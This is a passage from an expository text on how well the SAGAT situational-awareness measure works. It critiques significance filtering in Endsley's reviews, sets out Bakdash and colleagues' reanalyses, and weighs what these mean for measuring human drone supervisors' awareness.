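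### What a count of significant results can show

Chance alone could not produce a rate of 85.5 percent. If SAGAT scores were pure noise and every study tested all three levels of awareness, about 14 percent of studies would find at least one significant difference. Endsley also found that sensitivity did not depend on the field or the participants' experience. SAGAT scores evidently respond to many of the things that should affect awareness.

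The count does not show how large the differences were, because each study gets a full mark or none depending only on its p-value. A study of 200 operators might detect an improvement of 4 percentage points, too small for any designer to pay for, while a study of ten might miss an improvement of 15 points.

Studies also differ in how many tests they run that could detect a difference. Suppose a SAGAT study tests each of the three levels of situational awareness separately and has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real difference at each one. If the three tests are independent, 88 percent of such studies will find at least one difference. A study that tests only average response time, with an equally sensitive measure, will find a difference half the time. This could explain some of SAGAT's lead over other measures.

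A finding of no difference is also ambiguous, because researchers can expect a difference that doesn't exist. If automation leaves an operator's awareness unchanged and SAGAT finds no difference, the measure has worked, but the study counts as a failure. The count also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a measure that found a significant difference in every study would get a perfect score, whether or not awareness had changed. To check for false alarms, researchers would need experiments in which awareness should stay the same, such as a comparison of two displays that differ only in colour scheme.

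Publication bias could raise the figures further. Suppose researchers conduct 200 SAGAT studies, and 120 of them (60 percent) detect the expected difference. If all 120 are published but only 20 of the other 80 are, a reviewer will find 140 studies with a success rate of 86 percent, almost exactly what Endsley found. Nobody knows whether the real bias is this strong. The same bias would also have raised SPAM's figure, from about 31 percent to 64, so it would not explain why SAGAT does better. To explain that, the bias would have to favour SAGAT, perhaps because researchers who find no difference with the standard method are more inclined to blame their experiment and leave it unpublished.

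Moens and colleagues suggest that published results may also overstate how well the method works, because freeze queries have to be written for each task and those in published studies may be better than those that practitioners write. Drone queries that a team drafts quickly may therefore detect fewer than nine out of ten differences.

### Endsley's figures for predicting performance

In Endsley's review, 89 percent of the studies that used objective measures found that awareness predicted performance. The average correlation with performance was 0.459 for SAGAT and 0.411 for SPAM. Queries asked only at the end of a trial had the highest average, 0.533.

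A correlation of 0.46 would be useful. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of the operators in the top half for awareness would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

Both the 89 percent and the correlations depend on how Endsley chose which results to count. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) explain in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she gave a paper a full point if it contained at least one significant positive correlation between any measure of awareness and any measure of performance. She gave it half a point if its best result was borderline, and nothing if every result fell short. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten.

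The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that if the true correlation were 0.29, each test would have a 41 percent chance of reaching significance, and a paper with three independent tests would have a 79 percent chance of at least one significant result. Some papers reported far more correlations, and the average was above six. With six tests, the chance would rise to about 96 percent. Endsley's 89 percent is therefore roughly what an only modest correlation between awareness and performance would produce.

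### How dropping weak results raises an average

Endsley calculated the average correlation for each paper using only its significant and borderline results. To see the effect, suppose five teams each test 24 drone operators, and the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.29 in every study. The observed correlations will still vary by chance.

| Team | Observed correlation | One-tailed p-value | Kept in the average? |
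|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | .43 | No |
| 2 | 0.22 | .15 | No |
| 3 | 0.25 | .12 | No |
| 4 | 0.43 | .02 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.49 | .008 | Yes |

The five correlations average 0.29, the true value, but the two that pass the filter average 0.46. The average rises without any arithmetical mistake or invented data, because the filter excludes three teams that studied the same relationship but found weaker results.

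With 24 operators, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even borderline significant. An average that includes only correlations above that threshold can't fall below it, so it would suggest a relationship even if awareness had nothing to do with performance. Excluding weaker correlations also makes the remaining results look more consistent than they are. Endsley's 95 percent interval for SAGAT runs only from 0.43 to 0.49.

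The real data showed much the same pattern as the example. Bakdash and colleagues re-examined the 46 papers Endsley had used for predictiveness and found 38 that they could analyse, with 241 correlations reported in full. Only 117 passed the significance filter. The average was 0.29, compared with Endsley's 0.46, in a model that included all 241 correlations and allowed for results from the same paper tending to be alike. About 222 of the 241 correlations were below Endsley's average.

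Averages for SAGAT and end-of-trial queries fell similarly, while SPAM's fell less. SAGAT's small advantage over SPAM in predicting performance may therefore have come from the filter.

Even 0.29 may be too high. In 14 of the papers, Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 more correlations that researchers had evidently tested but not reported in detail, usually because they were not significant. Ten of the papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, and one of these counted ten participants as 54. Bakdash and colleagues kept these papers to make a like-for-like comparison, but would have excluded most of them from a proper review. Their figure comes from Endsley's list of papers, not a new search of the literature.

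### Whether every result belongs in the average

Endsley was selective because awareness of one thing need not affect every kind of performance. An operator who knows every drone's battery charge should be better at bringing drones back before their batteries run out, but there is no reason to expect her to finish the search sooner. Averaging the correlation for search time with the one for timely returns makes awareness look less useful than it is.

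Endsley used p-values to decide which results were relevant. If a study found that battery knowledge did not predict timely recalls, that result would be excluded as irrelevant, even though it should count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by writing down before the mission which queries should predict which outcomes, then reporting all of those correlations. Their average would probably be higher than 0.29, but whether it would reach 0.46 is unknown.

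Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, defend Endsley's figures in a reply to an article by de Winter and Eisma, who had argued that the field was fading and cited Bakdash's work as evidence that some of its concepts were invalid. Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash's group ignored the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. They also repeat the 89 percent and the correlation of 0.46 as evidence that awareness predicts performance. Repeating the figures doesn't strengthen the case, because they don't address the objection that the figures come from a selection of significant results.

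### Newer and larger reviews

The critique covered only papers that Endsley had chosen. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) searched the literature themselves for a separate meta-analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*. They collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and found an average of 0.26. The average was similar, at 0.24, in a 2020 version with 492 correlations from 38 papers.

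With a correlation of 0.26, about 58 percent of the operators in the top half for awareness would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 percent by chance. Awareness scores are therefore a poor basis for deciding who may supervise drones alone.

None of the ten measures in this average did much better than the rest. The average correlation for each was about medium or lower by the usual standards, under which about 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

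The variation between results matters at least as much as the average. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that individual correlations could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60. This range describes what a researcher might find with a new task, new queries and a new performance measure. It does not describe uncertainty about the average, which is clearly above zero (p < .001). Awareness might be strongly related to performance in one study, while in another, people with better awareness might perform slightly worse.

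Some of this variation probably depends on how much control participants have over the outcome. Moens and colleagues describe a review of sports research in which Huffman and colleagues found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance. Huffman's group thought this might be because athletes' performance also depends on their physical abilities. A drone supervisor's performance similarly depends on her software.

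Unreliable scores also weaken correlations. If the awareness scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the performance measure 0.8, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as about 0.26. Situational awareness may therefore be more strongly correlated with performance than the scores are. But a manager who wants to predict how an operator will perform has only the scores, so her predictions are limited by the weaker correlation.

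The latest meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026), is consistent with these findings. It combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and describes the association between awareness and task performance as moderate and positive. Of the seven factors it examined that might affect awareness, the type of task had the strongest association with it. This is another reason to test an average from other fields in drone supervision before relying on it there.

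Bakdash and colleagues go further in their meta-analysis, arguing that improving awareness may not lead to meaningful improvements in performance and that the main theories of situational awareness may need revising. The first claim is a fair warning to designers who treat a higher awareness score as proof of a better system. But the meta-analysis averages results from many kinds of task, and in some of them automation or physical skill may have determined the result. A better map could still help a supervisor a great deal when a drone fails.

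### Differences between people and changes within a person

Most of these correlations compare different people, and general skill may explain part of them, as in the swarm study. They can't show whether an operator performs better at moments when she is more aware. Suppose one drone supervisor usually scores about 80 percent at the freezes and runs excellent missions, while another usually scores about 60 percent and runs mediocre ones. Awareness and performance are correlated across the two supervisors, but each may perform just as well after scoring 10 points below her usual level as after scoring 10 points above it.

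Situational awareness is supposed to change from minute to minute, so a change in someone's awareness should affect what she does next. Loft and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*. In their simulation, participants monitored displays to track the behaviour of nearby contacts relative to their own vessel and to landmarks. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT and asked participants to rate their workload during the task.

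People with higher SAGAT scores performed better, as in earlier studies. But when a participant's own score changed, there was no evidence that her later performance changed with it. When she rated her workload higher than before, her later performance did fall.

One explanation is that the scores from single freezes are too noisy. If an operator who knows 70 percent of the answers gets 12 independent queries at each freeze, her scores at two freezes will differ by about 15 percentage points on average by chance alone, so a real change of 10 points would be hard to detect. The experiment did clearly detect changes in workload within a person, but a rating of one's own workload may fluctuate less by chance than a score from a dozen queries.

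It is also possible that ordinary ups and downs in awareness have little effect on performance in this task. A participant who has lost track of one contact can look at the display again when the simulation resumes, and may find what she needs before the lapse affects her work. Loft and colleagues call for more research on changes within people, which seems right, since the theory clearly implies that these changes should affect performance.

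Some designers want automation that takes over tasks when an operator is struggling. Loft and colleagues conclude that such systems are more likely to work if they respond to something that predicts how the operator will perform next, such as workload. A drone system that took control whenever a supervisor's awareness score dropped would often be reacting to noise, and it would have to freeze the mission to get the score.

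The result matters less when researchers compare interfaces. A new map may raise awareness by more than awareness normally fluctuates, and averaging over many freezes and operators removes most of the noise. Researchers still need to measure performance separately to find out whether the increase in awareness improves it.

### The recommendation and its main source

Moens and colleagues drew on 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring awareness. They found that SAGAT had the strongest evidence of validity and recommended it as current best practice, though other measures may suit particular purposes better.

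As conditions for this, they say researchers should use at least two or three freezes per scenario, ask about 10 to 15 queries at each, and avoid combining scores across freezes or levels. Freezes should also be three to six minutes apart, much longer than the one-minute minimum Endsley gave in 1995. Freezes at 6:10, 9:25 and 14:40 in a 20-minute drone mission would meet this standard, but freezes at 5:20, 12:05 and 13:30 would not. Researchers who randomize freeze times would have to program the computer to reject gaps outside this range.

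Although the recommendation draws on 14 reviews, Moens and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence they present for SAGAT's validity comes from two reviews by Endsley, published in 2020 and 2021. Endsley developed SAGAT and the theory behind it and has her own consulting firm, so she has a professional interest in the method's success. Only four of the 14 reviews reported assessing the quality of the studies they included.

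Moens and colleagues reply that Endsley's reviews summarize more than 200 studies by many researchers. This answers well the worry that SAGAT works only when its inventor uses it, but it answers less well the worry about the reviews themselves, because one person still decided which studies to include, which differences theory predicted, and what counted as a success. For predictiveness, those decisions raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues also had trouble reproducing some of Endsley's results from her data.

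They did not reanalyse her sensitivity figures, though they point out that there too she counted a study as a success if it had at least one significant result. Their successful reanalysis of predictiveness shows how someone could check those figures. Researchers with no stake in SAGAT or its rivals could return to the 152 studies, decide from each paper's introduction which differences its theory predicted, and record the size of every one, significant or not. SAGAT would probably still look good, because 85.5 percent is well above chance and many independent teams contributed to that figure. Designers would also learn how large an improvement in awareness must be for the method to detect it reliably, which they can't learn from the percentage of successful studies.
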